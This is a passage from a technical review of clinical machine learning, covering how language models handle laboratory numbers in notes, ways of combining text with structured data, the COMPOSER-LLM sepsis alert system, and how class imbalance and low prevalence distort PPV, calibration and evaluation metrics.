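Some errors remain even if developers label more notes, because the usual ways of turning text into inputs handle numbers badly. The meaning of a number depends on its context. A blood pressure of 90/60 is ordinary in a small, healthy 20-year-old but worrying in a man whose blood pressure is usually 150/90. A lactate written as "4.1" is high in millimoles per litre but very low in milligrams per decilitre, which some laboratories use. A creatinine of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre is often within the normal range for men, but it is 50% above a baseline of 0.8, which meets the common definition of acute kidney injury if the rise took less than a week. The order of results also matters, since a lactate that drops from 4.1 to 1.6 in six hours suggests that treatment is working. According to *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in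 clinical chemistry, laboratory reports also contain information that depends on the method and instrument, so the same figure can mean different things in two hospitals.

### What happens to "lactate 4.1"

Word-count methods often discard numbers before training. Balch and colleagues removed all numbers from their operation notes, a step that would reduce both "lactate 4.1" and "lactate 0.9" to "lactate". If a developer keeps the numbers, "4.1" gets its own column, with no connection to the columns for "4.0" and "4.2". The classifier then learns a weight for each value from the few notes that contain it, and has no weight for a value that never appeared in training. The "4.1" column also counts a high lactate of 4.1 and a normal potassium of 4.1 as the same thing.

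Concept extraction turns "lactate" into a code for the substance or the test and usually discards the number. If the doctor wrote "elevated lactate", the program may find a code for the abnormal finding, but in that case the doctor has already compared the value with the normal range.

Pre-trained encoders and LLMs split text into tokens, so "lactate 4.1" would typically become "lac", "tate", "4", "." and "1". The split loses no information, but the network has to reassemble the number, match it to lactate rather than to the potassium result beside it, and compare it with a limit. Training a model to predict hidden words teaches it little about limits, because 3.9 and 4.1 are almost equally good guesses after "lactate", although they fall on opposite sides of a cutoff of 4.

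### Thresholds in 2018 and since

Teams in the 2018 round of n2c2, a series of shared tasks on clinical text, had to decide from patients' notes who met each of 13 criteria for a trial. Two criteria depended on a number: creatinine above the normal limit, and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) between 6.5 and 9.5 percent. *Evaluating shallow and deep learning strategies for the 2018 n2c2 shared task* (Oleynik, Kugic and colleagues, 2019) compared hand-written rules with several trained classifiers, using notes from 202 patients for training and 86 for testing.

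For HbA1c, the rules written by Oleynik and colleagues found the value with a text pattern, compared it with the two limits and classified 81 of the 86 patients correctly. A linear classifier on tf-idf word counts got 56 right, and giving every patient the more common answer would have got 51. For creatinine, the rules got 72 right, while the word-count classifier and the constant answer each got 62. Oleynik and colleagues explain that the trained classifiers would have needed far more data to cover all the values, and a nonlinear method to represent a range with two limits. Laboratory tables pasted into the text caused problems for the rules, as did sentences such as "BUN and creatinine were 32 and 1.2", where the second number belongs to the second test.

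LLMs have removed part of this problem. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, asked 17 models about vital signs from MIMIC-IV emergency records. They presented the same measurements as structured fields, as sentences in one fixed pattern, and in wording taken from real patient descriptions. GPT-5 answered these percentages correctly:

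| Task | Structured fields | Note-style text |
|---|---|---|
| Find a value at a given time | 100 | 98.8 |
| Calculate, e.g. mean arterial pressure | 97.3 | 93.5 |
| Find when a value first crossed a limit, or its highest or lowest point | 86.7 | 72.2 |
| Count the readings that meet a condition | 78.6 | 62.2 |

Most of the 17 models found single values more than 85 percent of the time, but a few scored under 5 percent on comparisons. The hardest comparison for nearly all the models was finding the first time a value fell below a limit, which a program must do to detect low blood pressure. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the wording in the counting task, abbreviations and missing units, as in "BP 90/60", caused most of the errors, while changes to punctuation or order had little effect. Extra training on medical text often made models worse at arithmetic. Phi-3.5-mini calculated correctly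 from structured fields 76 percent of the time, while MediPhi, its medical version, did so 22 percent of the time.

These figures probably understate how well LLMs handle one laboratory value in one note. Some patients in the benchmark had up to 50 sets of readings, the note-style texts were about twice as long as the structured ones, and four of the 100 note-style texts checked contained mistakes. OpenAI has also since replaced GPT-5. Still, a drop of about 15 points from a change of wording is large.

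Similar errors occur with real notes. Shashikumar and Nemati's *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis* includes answers that Mixtral 8x7B, an open LLM, gave about one emergency patient. The model answered "no" to both low blood pressure and a fast pulse, citing the correct readings, but it answered "yes" to organ dysfunction, citing low blood pressure and a fast pulse. It also cited the patient's chronic kidney disease, confusing old organ damage with new, an error that already affects Sepsis-3 labels.

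It is safer to use the LLM to find the number and ordinary code to make the comparison. *PHENO-RAG*, a tool for liver cancer reports, combines LLMs with text patterns to extract values. On 100 cases, its best combination scored 0.99 for agreement with the reference on AFP, a tumour marker, and 0.78 on nodule diameter, where 1 is perfect agreement. The diameter score may be lower because a report can describe several nodules. When the laboratory system holds the value, a hospital can read it directly from there, as Oleynik and colleagues point out.

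### Three ways to join the two kinds of data

Papers do not use the names for these methods consistently. In *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026), "late fusion" means averaging the scores of separate models, but in *Automatic Cardiac Risk Management Classification using large-context Electronic Patients Health Records* (2026) it means joining lists of features just before the final layer. Describing what a method combines, such as scores or features, is clearer than using its name.

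The simplest option is to write the numbers into the text. Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, put lines such as "Heart Rate: 92 bpm" and "Creatinine: 1.4 mg/dL" above the clinical note and fine-tuned language models on the combined text. They tested the models on predicting deaths among 21,139 intensive-care admissions, transplant failure among 1,516 kidney recipients and urgency in more than 18,000 ambulance records. On all three tasks, the method matched or beat systems with a separate component for each kind of data. It also beat a tree-based model that a German transplant centre was already using.

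*DeliMF* (2026), a study of delirium in intensive care, suggests the opposite. Its system kept the measurements as a time series and combined them with features from radiology reports. The researchers also rebuilt a competing system that writes the structured record out as text, and its AUROC was more than eight points lower on the same patients. The gap may be somewhat too large, because researchers seldom tune a rebuilt competitor as carefully as their own system. But the competing system also discarded the order of the measurements, whereas Ravichandran and colleagues listed successive averages in sequence. Writing numbers out as text is probably adequate for a short list of values but risky for a long series in which the trend matters.

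Joining feature vectors keeps numerical data in numerical form. A model converts the note into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, the program joins this list to the laboratory values, and a classifier learns from the combined list. Datta, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction*, had an LLM write a prediction with its reasons, converted the reasons into 384 numbers and added these and the LLM's probability to the structured features. For readmission within 30 days, removing the LLM's reasoning lowered the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.70. For death in hospital, models that used only the notes were near chance, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.53, while the full system reached 0.92. The structured features therefore provided nearly all the predictive power in that task, and they included diagnosis codes, a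 likely source of leakage.

The last option is to train separate models and combine their scores. If a structured model gives a patient a risk of 0.30, a note model gives 0.80 and the developer weights them 0.6 and 0.4, the combined score is 0.50. In the metastasis study, the weights were proportional to each model's AUPRC on validation data. This method is easy to inspect, and either model can run alone if the other's input is missing. But each model passes on only one number, so the combined score can't account for how a fact in the note changes the meaning of a structured value. For example, a seizure can raise lactate for an hour or two without any infection. A single model given both "seizure on arrival" and the lactate of 4.1 could learn to discount the lactate.

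### Scale, gaps, contradictions and imbalance

Lab values and text embeddings need a common scale when they are joined as features. Platelet counts run in the hundreds and creatinine is usually near 1, while the entries of an embedding are often small fractions. A penalty on large weights falls hardest on features with small values, regardless of their importance, because they need larger weights to have the same effect. The usual remedy is to subtract the training mean and divide by the standard deviation, so with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a lactate of 4.1 becomes 1.4. Decision trees don't need this because they only compare each value with a cutoff. Scaling does not fix mixed units, so a creatinine of 106 micromoles per litre has to be converted to 1.2 milligrams per decilitre first. Combining scores from separate models raises a similar problem, because a 0.7 from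 a badly calibrated note model does not mean the same as a 0.7 from the structured-data model.

A missing value can be informative. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* (Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues, 2024) studied a UK hospital where staff took blood only when there was a clinical reason. Patients without a recorded early warning score were younger, stayed for less time and died less often. Replacing a missing lactate value with the average therefore makes a patient who looked too well to test resemble the sicker patients whom staff did test. Adding a column that records whether anyone ran the test avoids this, but it also gives the model indirect information about how worried the clinician was. In text, a language model would read filled-in values the same way as measurements. In one example record that Ravichandran and colleagues print,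 the blood pH is 7.4 and the inspired oxygen is 0.21 (room air) at all four time points. Those could be measurements or normal values that a program inserted.

Notes and tables also contradict each other. *EHRCon* (2024) found 1,168 inconsistencies between notes and the structured tables of the same record, 727 of them in discharge summaries. Over a third involved the laboratory table. About 56 percent concerned time, and 58 percent of those were one-hour differences. These one-hour differences, roughly a third of all the inconsistencies, would rarely change a prediction.

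A note can appear to contradict a table when the table is only missing the information. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) separates claims that the table contradicts from claims on which the table has no data. If a note says "lactate 4.1 at referring hospital" and the table has no such result, the note may be the only source, and a program that always favors the table would lose the value. If the table shows 1.6 for the same hour, the note may contain a line pasted from an older note. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) describes a probabilistic model, with links drawn by experts, that adjusts a text classifier's output when the table conflicts with it or lacks the information. It improved calibration, but only on simulated records. Until someone tests such a method on real patients, it is sensible to pass on both values with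 their times and flag the conflict.

When a classifier combines numbers and text, one source can dominate the other. Suppose a developer joins 20 laboratory values to an embedding of 768 numbers and trains a random forest that considers 28 randomly chosen features at each split, a common setting for 788 features. Nearly half of the splits would then consider no laboratory values. Datta and colleagues compressed their combined features before the final classifier, which reduces the problem. The structured data can also dominate. In the delirium study, adding radiology reports did not significantly change the AUROC, though it raised the AUPRC. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* compares each source alone with both together, which shows whether the second source contributes anything.

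### Triage notes against an early warning score

Watson and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 174,393 emergency admissions to Salford Royal Hospital in England. They predicted death in hospital or admission to critical care within 24 hours of arrival, which happened to about 5 percent of patients. Their benchmark was the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs and uses no text. They trained LightGBM, a decision-tree method, and BioClinicalBERT, an encoder pre-trained on hospital notes from MIMIC. Their main measure was average precision, another way of calculating the AUPRC. NEWS scored 0.12.

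| Inputs | LightGBM | BioClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Core structured data | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Extended structured data | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Core structured data and triage text | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Extended structured data and triage text | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Triage text and demographics only | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the same encoder, adding text raised average precision from 0.80 to 0.92 with the core data and from 0.66 to 0.92 with the extended data. The difference in the abstract between 0.92 for models with triage notes and 0.75 for tree-based models does not measure the gain from adding text, because the tree model that scored 0.75 also had the text, as embeddings.

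The extended data added more blood tests and scores for frailty and other illnesses. With these additions, the tree model improved from 0.39 to 0.70, while the encoder fell from 0.80 to 0.66. The encoder probably handles numbers badly, since it lost accuracy when given more relevant measurements. This would fit the evidence on tokens above.

Leakage could account for part of the high scores. The core structured data included the patient's main diagnosis and admission specialty. Watson and colleagues state that they used only data from admission, but hospitals often settle the main diagnosis later, and a specialty such as critical care would nearly reveal the outcome. Without the triage notes, the encoder relied more on the diagnosis and specialty. Both versions of the encoder had these fields, so leakage from them would inflate both scores, 0.80 and 0.92, and would not by itself explain the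 difference. The triage text could also leak the outcome if staff could edit it after the patient had moved to critical care.

The result for triage text and demographics alone is the least exposed to this problem. Watson and colleagues write in their discussion that the free text alone reached 0.92, but their results give 0.55, which is still far above NEWS. Rerunning the full model without the diagnosis and specialty, on the triage text as staff first saved it, would show how much of the rest of its performance is real. Repeating the study at a second hospital would also help, since all these results come from one site.

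### COMPOSER-LLM

The most fully documented attempt to combine numbers and text in a working hospital is COMPOSER-LLM, a sepsis warning system that runs hourly at two emergency departments of the University of California San Diego. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the original COMPOSER, a neural network that uses only structured data and is designed to mark a case as indeterminate when the data look erroneous or too incomplete. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the addition of an LLM that reads notes only when COMPOSER is unsure. The 2025 study labels cases using the Sepsis-3 definition.

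1. COMPOSER scores the patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. A score of 0.75 or more triggers an alert whatever the notes contain, and a score below 0.5 triggers nothing.
2. For scores in between, a search program picks the five passages of the patient's notes that best match each sign in question, such as fever or jaundice.
3. Mixtral 8x7B answers yes or no for each sign, three times, and the majority counts.
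4. A calculator ranks 19 conditions by how well they fit the signs. They include severe sepsis and conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis.
5. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the LLM also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The calculator uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prevalence of a condition by the probability of each observed sign given that condition, treating the signs as independent. The team tuned those probabilities on development data, so they may not match the rates seen in patients. In the simpler version that Shashikumar and Nemati describe, the probability given sepsis is 0.05 for low blood pressure and 0.9 for a positive blood culture. However, in the study by Rhee and colleagues, most patients who met similar criteria for sepsis had no positive culture.

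The development figures below come from *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM*. The validation data cover October to December 2023. The silent trial, in which nobody saw the output, covers 754 visits in May and June 2024.

| Data | COMPOSER sensitivity | COMPOSER PPV | COMPOSER-LLM sensitivity | COMPOSER-LLM PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 76.7% | 27.2% | 72.8% | 57.3% |
| Validation | 72.9% | 22.6% | 72.1% | 52.9% |
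| Silent trial | 70.8% | 25.1% | 70.8% | 58.2% |

In the validation data, false alarms in a 20-bed unit would fall from about 18 a day to about 4. The silent trial is encouraging because the LLM often worked from unfinished notes. The division of labour also seems to matter, because when Shashikumar and colleagues simply asked Mixtral whether an uncertain patient had sepsis, sensitivity was 34.4 percent and PPV 35.1 percent.

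The PPV figures are probably too high, however, because the team counted alerts differently for patients with and without sepsis. For a septic patient, an alert counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions. For a patient without sepsis, it counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. Yet the live rule sends an alert for anyone with severe sepsis in the top five and a suspected bacterial infection. For example, alerts might go out for 70 septic patients, 60 non-septic patients for whom severe sepsis ranks first, and 60 for whom it ranks second to fifth. The paper's method would give a PPV of 54 percent, but 37 percent of the alerts nurses received would be correct. Shashikumar and colleagues do not report a PPV that uses the same rule for all patients, so the size of the overestimate is unknown.

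The sensitivity figures are also too high because the tests included only patients whose COMPOSER score passed 0.5 at least once, so septic patients who never reached it do not count as missed. The LLM cannot help detect these patients, because it never reads their notes. For example, if a confused patient has normal blood results and a score that stays below 0.5, the system does not use the triage nurse's worried note.

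Two clinicians from the team reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients (62 percent) had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert went off. In *COMPOSER-LLM*, a blog post about the project, the team argues that counting these alerts as correct raises the "effective" PPV above 80 percent. The arithmetic is right, but it changes the target from sepsis to suspected infection. The argument is also partly circular, because in the uncertain range the system sends an alert only if the LLM has found a suspicion of infection in the same record.

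The original COMPOSER was sending live alerts in San Diego during all these tests. As with the updated Epic model, the alerts may have prompted some of the doctors' orders. They may also have influenced the notes that the LLM read. The team left out predictions for patients who had already received antibiotics, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

COMPOSER-LLM replaced COMPOSER in live use in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares 2,539 alerts from the 20 months before the change with 1,978 from the eight months after it. The share of clinicians who answered an alert with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30 percent to 18–22 percent. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

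This is evidence that clinicians found a smaller share of the alerts pointless, although other changes in the departments over more than two years could have contributed. However, the counts work out to about 127 alerts a month before the change and 247 after it, while a system with twice the PPV and the same sensitivity should send about half as many. The number of "no infection suspected" answers also rose, from about 35 a month to about 49, even though their share fell. More patients, a different way of logging alerts or false alarms that the earlier tests did not count could each explain the increase, which the abstract does not address. The abstract also doesn't report sensitivity, so readers cannot tell whether the LLM silenced alerts for patients who had sepsis.

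## Rare conditions and class imbalance

Most admitted patients do not have the condition a classifier looks for, and that alone can make most of its alerts false. Developers often respond by adding positive cases to the training data or giving them more weight. This changes what the classifier learns, but the condition remains just as rare in the hospital.

Class imbalance in the training data means that the classifier has few positive examples to learn from. If 1 percent of 1,000 labelled notes are positive, it has only ten notes from which to learn how clinicians describe the condition. A developer can fix this by finding and labelling more positive notes. Low prevalence, by contrast, means that few of the patients on whom the hospital uses the classifier have the condition. If 1 admission in 100 involves opioid misuse, each of the other 99 could trigger a false alert, even if the developer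 trained the classifier on equal numbers of both classes.

### From specificity to false alerts

PPV follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence by simple counting. Among N patients, N × prevalence have the condition, and the classifier flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The remaining N × (1 − prevalence) do not have it, and the classifier flags a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. PPV is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

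PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In the earlier example of 1,000 admissions, sensitivity was 0.80, specificity 910/950 and prevalence 0.05, and the formula gives the same PPV of 0.50 as the table did. For a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.98, the PPV depends on prevalence like this:

| Prevalence | PPV | False alerts in every 100 alerts |
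|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 8 |
| 5% | 0.72 | 28 |
| 1.1% | 0.36 | 64 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 95 |

When a condition is rare, almost all the possible improvement in positive predictive value (PPV) comes from raising specificity. At a prevalence of 1.1 percent, raising sensitivity from 0.98 to 1 would leave the PPV at 0.36, while raising specificity from 0.98 to 0.99 would increase it to 0.53.

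### An AUROC of 0.99 and a PPV of 0.37

*External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* (Afshar, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes a test by the group behind the Wisconsin opioid screener in a hospital where recorded opioid misuse was rare. The group trained a neural network on concept codes from notes at Loyola University Medical Center in Illinois, then ran it unchanged at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. Nurses at Rush asked newly admitted patients about illegal drugs and non-medical use of prescription drugs in the past year. Patients who reported any use then took the ten-item Drug Abuse Screening Test, and a score of at least 2, with an opioid among the drugs, counted as opioid misuse. Staff completed this screening for 56,227 of 82,881 unplanned admissions and found opioid misuse in 628 (1.1 percent).

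With all the notes from each stay, the classifier's AUROC was 0.99. At the best cutoff, sensitivity and specificity were both 0.98, but the PPV was only 0.37. The classifier missed about ten of the 628 admissions with opioid misuse, but it also flagged 1,081 that were negative on the questionnaire. Even with an AUROC of 0.99, about 1 percent of patients without misuse score higher, on average, than a patient with it. Here, that is 556 patients, almost as many as there were true cases. In a clinic where 20 percent of patients misused opioids, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 0.92.

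That last figure is correct only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change, and they rarely do. At Loyola, where the sample deliberately included many patients at high risk, the classifier's sensitivity was 0.79 and its specificity 0.91. Most Rush patients without opioid misuse probably had nothing resembling it in their notes, which made them easy to rule out. With Loyola's sensitivity and specificity, the PPV at Rush would have been 0.09.

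Part of the high AUROC may also come from leakage. The researchers excluded the questionnaire fields from the input but included consult notes from the whole stay. Because Rush had started the screening along with an addiction consult service, a positive questionnaire could lead to a consult note about opioids, which the classifier then read. As a check, Afshar and colleagues reran the classifier on notes from the first 24 hours only. The AUROC was still 0.98, but the AUPRC fell from 0.79 to 0.71. A screening tool has to work with these early notes, so the first-day results are the better guide to its value.

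### Recalibration and a stricter cutoff

The classifier's predicted risks at Rush were too high at every level. About a third of the patients in its training sample had misused opioids, so it had learned to expect misuse far more often than it occurred at Rush. If only the prevalence differs between two hospitals, a simple correction is enough:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds of the condition in the hospital / odds in the training data)

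The odds are the probability divided by 1 minus the probability. They were about 1 to 2 in the training sample and 1 to 88.5 at Rush, so the correction divides the predicted odds by about 44. A predicted risk of 0.50 becomes 0.02, and one of 0.90 becomes 0.17.

Afshar and colleagues used a more flexible method, isotonic regression, which assigns each score a new risk based on observed outcomes and never gives a higher score a lower risk. They report a sensitivity of 0.81 and a PPV of 0.72 after recalibration, but the paper's table shows that these figures come from different cutoffs. One cutoff gave a sensitivity of 0.81 and a PPV of 0.70, and the other gave a sensitivity of 0.78 and a PPV of 0.72. The counts below are calculated from the reported rates and rounded to the nearest ten.

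| Version | Sensitivity | PPV | Cases found | Cases missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, best cutoff | 0.98 | 0.37 | 620 | 10 | 1,080 |
| Recalibrated, cutoff 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 510 | 120 | 220 |
| Recalibrated, cutoff 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 350 | 280 | 80 |
| Recalibrated, first-day notes | 0.75 | 0.61 | 470 | 160 | 300 |

The higher PPV, which Afshar and colleagues credit to recalibration, came from a stricter cutoff. Recalibration kept patients in the same order, so it could not separate them any better, and a stricter cutoff on the original scores would have had much the same effect. The stricter cutoff also missed about 110 more cases. Recalibration does provide a score that clinicians can interpret as a risk, so they can choose a cutoff by weighing missed cases against needless alerts. The researchers describe no separate group of Rush patients for fitting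 the recalibration, so the recalibrated results may be slightly optimistic.

The same table shows that two decimal places are too few for reporting the specificity of a test for a rare condition. It gives a specificity of 0.99 at every cutoff from 0.35 to 0.60, while the PPV rises from 0.67 to 0.82. The PPVs imply that the specificity rose from about 0.995 to 0.999. Putting the rounded value of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.81 into the formula gives a PPV of 0.48.

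### What the chart review found

A trained reviewer read the charts behind the 1,081 apparent false alerts and judged opioid misuse at least probable in 533 of them, or 49 percent. Afshar and colleagues conclude that patients had under-reported their drug use to the screeners. Counting all 533 as correct would raise the original classifier's PPV from 0.37 to about 0.68.

Counting all 533 cases as misuse is probably too generous. The reviewer called misuse definite in 99 cases and highly probable in 21. The other 413 were "probable", a category that included patients in remission and patients with a history of misuse but no sign of it in the current stay. The questionnaire asked only about the past year, so someone who stopped using heroin five years ago could truthfully answer no. Counting only the definite and highly probable cases raises the positive predictive value to about 0.43. The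 relevant figure depends on whether the hospital wants to find current misuse or anyone at risk of relapse.

The review also covered only the cases where the classifier and the questionnaire disagreed, which favours the classifier, and the reviewer used the same notes as the classifier. The paper's counts imply that the reviewer placed all ten patients whom the questionnaire had identified and the classifier had missed in the "definitely not" category, presumably because their charts never mentioned the opioid misuse they had reported themselves.

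Two thirds of the cases in that category involved misuse of another substance, most often alcohol. The classifier's average score for the whole category was 0.81, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.09 after the simple correction for prevalence.

### Good scores from flagging nobody

Like accuracy, the weighted F1 can look good for a program that flags nobody. It is the average of the F1 for patients with the condition and the F1 for patients without it, weighted by class size. Suppose 10 percent of patients have the condition and the program flags nobody. For the negative class, PPV is 0.90 and sensitivity is 1, so F1 is 0.95. For the positive class, F1 is 0. The weighted F1 is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.85.

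In a 2023 simulation, Chaturvedi and colleagues trained nine kinds of classifier to recognise discharge codes for hypertension in MIMIC-III notes. With 200 notes, 10 percent of them positive, the weighted F1 ranged from 0.85 to 0.91, which looks respectable, but the AUROC ranged from 0.30 to 0.63.

The test set was a fifth of the 200 notes, or about 40, of which four were positive. A classifier that found one of the four and made no other mistakes would have a weighted F1 of 0.90, so the full range of scores, from 0.85 to 0.91, amounts to a difference of roughly one note. Seven of the nine classifiers had the same weighted F1, 0.91, with the same confidence interval, which suggests that they gave nearly identical answers and flagged almost nobody. The paper names one of the seven, k-nearest neighbours, as the best for small samples, but it only tied with the other six in this setting. The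 AUROCs are not informative either, because with four positive and 36 negative notes, random guessing would often give an AUROC anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

Increasing the data to 5,000 notes, with the positive share still at 10 percent, raised the best AUROC to 0.73 but left the best weighted F1 at 0.91. Splitting 5,000 notes equally between the classes raised the best AUROC further, to 0.83, but lowered the best weighted F1 to 0.76. Judged by weighted F1 alone, rare conditions would appear easier to detect than common ones. The F1 of the positive class avoids this problem because it is 0 for a classifier that never flags anyone. A similar doubt applies to *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (Irany and Akwafuo, 2026), which presents especially strong results on radiology reports where negated and unmentioned findings are common.

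A model that ranks patients well can also look poor because of its cutoff. Ventura (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, used structured data from 17,018 Brazilian patients with covid-19 to predict who would need dialysis, which 9.5 percent did. The model's AUROC was 0.93, but its accuracy was 0.910, barely above the 0.905 achieved by never predicting dialysis. Its sensitivity was only 0.37 and its PPV 0.54. Accuracy, sensitivity and PPV were all calculated at a cutoff of 0.5, which treats a missed patient and a needless warning as equally harmful. A lower cutoff would find more patients without changing the model.

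### Class weights, copies and synthetic cases

Developers can make a rare class count for more in training by weighting or resampling the cases. Class weights multiply the penalty for mistakes on the rare class. If 1 percent of the cases are positive, a weight of 99 gives the positives as much total influence as the negatives. Random oversampling has nearly the same effect by copying positive cases until the classes are equal in size, and random undersampling discards negative cases instead.

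SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates new positive cases. It takes a positive case, finds its nearest positive neighbours, usually five, and places a synthetic case at a random point on the line between it and one of them. Between two patients with lactates of 3 and 5, it might place one with 4.2. This interpolation makes less sense for word counts. The midpoint between a note that mentions heroin once and one that mentions methadone once would have half a mention of each, which is impossible in a real note.

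All these methods train the model as if the condition were more common than it is. With a weight of 99, the predicted odds come out about 99 times too high. A patient whose true risk is 0.01 gets a predicted risk of 0.50, and one whose true risk is 0.05 gets 0.84. The order of the patients hardly changes, so the problem can't be detected from the AUROC.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this with logistic regression on simulated structured data. When 1 percent of the simulated patients had the event, oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE all raised the log of the predicted odds by about 4.5 or more. The logarithm of 99 is 4.6, so the error was about as large as theory predicts. None of the methods systematically improved the AUROC. Undersampling often lowered it, which is unsurprising, because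 it cut a training set of 2,500 patients to about 50.

One study used data on 3,369 women with ovarian or nearby tumours, 20 percent of them malignant, to compare an uncorrected model with models trained after three kinds of resampling. With a cutoff of 0.5, the uncorrected model had a sensitivity of about 0.30 and a specificity of 0.96. Lowering its cutoff to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave about the same balance as resampling with a cutoff of 0.5, with sensitivity between 0.69 and 0.75 and specificity between 0.74 and 0.78. Only the uncorrected model's predicted risks stayed accurate. Resampling inflated the risks so much that using the resampled models to choose patients for treatment at a risk of 0.3 or more would have done more harm than treating nobody.

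If weighting the rare class by w multiplies the predicted odds by w, a cutoff of 0.5 on the weighted model selects the same patients as a cutoff of 1 / (1 + w) on the unweighted one. With a weight of 99, the equivalent cutoff is 0.01, which means accepting up to 99 false positives for each true positive. A developer who balances the classes and leaves the cutoff at 0.5 has therefore made a clinical choice about how many false positives to accept, perhaps without noticing.

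Later studies of structured data extended the finding to other algorithms. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested six algorithms in simulations, including random forests and support vector machines. Models without an imbalance correction were always at least as well calibrated as models with one, and adjusting the average predicted risk afterwards did not always restore calibration. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a formula for undoing the distortion that random over- or undersampling causes.

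Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested resampling on ten real data sets with 605,842 patients. Resampling changed the AUROC by a median of −0.002 to −0.01, depending on the method, and made the predicted risks less accurate. The AUROC clearly improved only for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised it from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered the AUPRC from 0.22 to 0.19 and increased the average squared error of the predicted risks from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues resampled only to equal class sizes, and they caution that very small, highly imbalanced data sets may behave differently.

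Abdelhay, Shatnawi and colleagues (2025), in the review protocol *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*, state that imbalance systematically reduces the sensitivity and fairness of medical models. Sensitivity does fall at a fixed cutoff of 0.5, but the ovarian tumour data show that a lower cutoff can recover it.

Giving positive notes more weight, or adding extra copies of them, could still plausibly help a neural network start learning to classify text, and the developer could then recalibrate it. These networks usually learn from small batches of notes, and if 1 percent of notes are positive, 72 percent of random batches of 32 contain no positive notes. The studies of structured data mostly used other kinds of model with far fewer inputs, so the question remains open for text.

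In *A Keyword-Enhanced Approach to Handle Class Imbalance in Clinical Text Classification*, Blanchard, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested class weights while sorting 177,185 cancer pathology reports by tumour site and type. The weights improved results for rare tumours but worsened them for common ones. They also gave the network no information about which of the thousands of words in a rare report matter. For tumours of the cornea, the word pairs that most influenced the network mostly referred to the eye in general, with or without weights. Adding short lists of medical terms for each class to the training data fixed this. Accuracy improved for tumours with fewer than 50 training reports and stayed steady for common ones.

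### Copying cases before the split

A developer who oversamples has to split the data into training and test sets first. If the developer instead copies each positive note until it appears ten times and then assigns a random fifth of all notes to the test set, almost every positive test note will also be in the training set, and a classifier can get it right by memorising it. The test set is also no longer realistic, because half of its notes are positive. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.98 would have a PPV of 0.98 on this test set but 0.36 at Rush.

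In *Natural language processing of radiology reports for the detection of thromboembolic diseases*, Pham, Névéol and colleagues (2014) used 573 French reports on scans for blood clots. They set aside 100 at random as a test set before tripling the positive reports in the rest, so the test set kept its natural imbalance. They avoided cross-validation because copies of the same report could have ended up in both the training and test data.

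*Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, a study of models based on medical images, used purely random data to measure how large the error can be. When the researchers applied SMOTE only to the training part, the AUROC was about 0.5, as it should be. When they applied it before the split, the models seemed to perform much better than chance, regardless of sample size.

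### AUROC against AUPRC

Many machine-learning researchers recommend AUPRC over AUROC when the positive class is rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a classifier for imbalanced data, warns that negative cases can dominate AUROC, so that a large improvement on the rare class barely changes it. *Graph Neural Networks in Multi-Omics Cancer Research* (2025), a survey, calls AUPRC particularly informative for rare events because it ignores true negatives. The Rush results partly support this advice, since restricting the notes to the first day lowered the AUPRC by 0.08 and the AUROC by only 0.01.

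McDermott and colleagues argue that rarity is the wrong reason to prefer AUPRC to AUROC. They found 424 papers that recommend AUPRC for rare outcomes. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only sources that don't make the claim. In their analysis, the choice depends on whether mistakes among the highest-scored cases should count more than others, as they do in AUPRC but not in AUROC.

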